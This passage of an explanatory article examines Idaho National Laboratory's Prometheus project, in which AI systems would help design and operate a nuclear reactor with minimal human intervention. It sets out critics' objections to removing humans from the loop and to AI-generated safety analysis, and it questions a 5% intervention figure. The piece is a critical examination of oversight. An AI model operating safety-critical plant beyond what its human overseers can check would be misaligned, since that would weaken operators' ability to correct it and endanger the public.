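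Descriptions of the main project, Prometheus, differ on how much the AI would do. Idaho National Laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January that Prometheus would demonstrate a reactor that AI systems designed and operated "with minimal human intervention" (Wagner (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner*). According to the laboratory's *Prometheus*, the system would monitor operations and recommend actions while people kept oversight. If the AI only recommends actions, an operator must approve them first, whereas if it operates the reactor, the operator can at most switch it off. The department has selected the project for $60 million over three years, subject to appropriations, according to the laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (July 2026).

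Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that the plans amounted to "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". Khlaaf called this unheard of in safety-critical systems and especially objected to combining it with AI-generated safety analysis. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, feared that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident, or that people would lose the knowledge to respond.

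Wagner argues that AI can detect failing components days or weeks in advance and take over routine monitoring, freeing operators for complex decisions. Wagner also told Congress that licensed operators would keep ultimate responsibility for safety. Cost is another reason to automate, since a small reactor sells less electricity to pay for a control-room crew.

Rare human intervention has precedents. Autopilots already do most of the flying on airliners, and Part 53 provides for self-reliant reactors, though the NRC wants highly robust protections for them. Khlaaf's concern about using AI both to analyse a reactor's safety and to operate it is therefore a stronger objection than the low rate of intervention. Similar AI models could share the same false assumption in both roles, and a small staff would have less chance of noticing it.

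The 5% figure is also of little use for judging safety until someone defines it. It could mean that people would intervene for up to 438 hours a year, or that they would take up to 50 of every 1,000 control actions. Under either definition, the estimate covers only normal operations, so it can't be used to determine who has final authority in an emergency. A regulator would learn more from how long the plant stays safe if nobody responds, and from how well operators perform in drills after months of doing very little.

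There is little evidence from operation yet. Wagner cites an autonomous demonstration at a non-nuclear test facility and a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors a real machine) of a nuclear reactor. According to Vilim, the project's early results include cutting a two-week plant workflow to about 24 hours and speeding up component design and manufacturing analysis. These results may help companies build reactors sooner, but they do not show that an AI can run one safely with fewer people.
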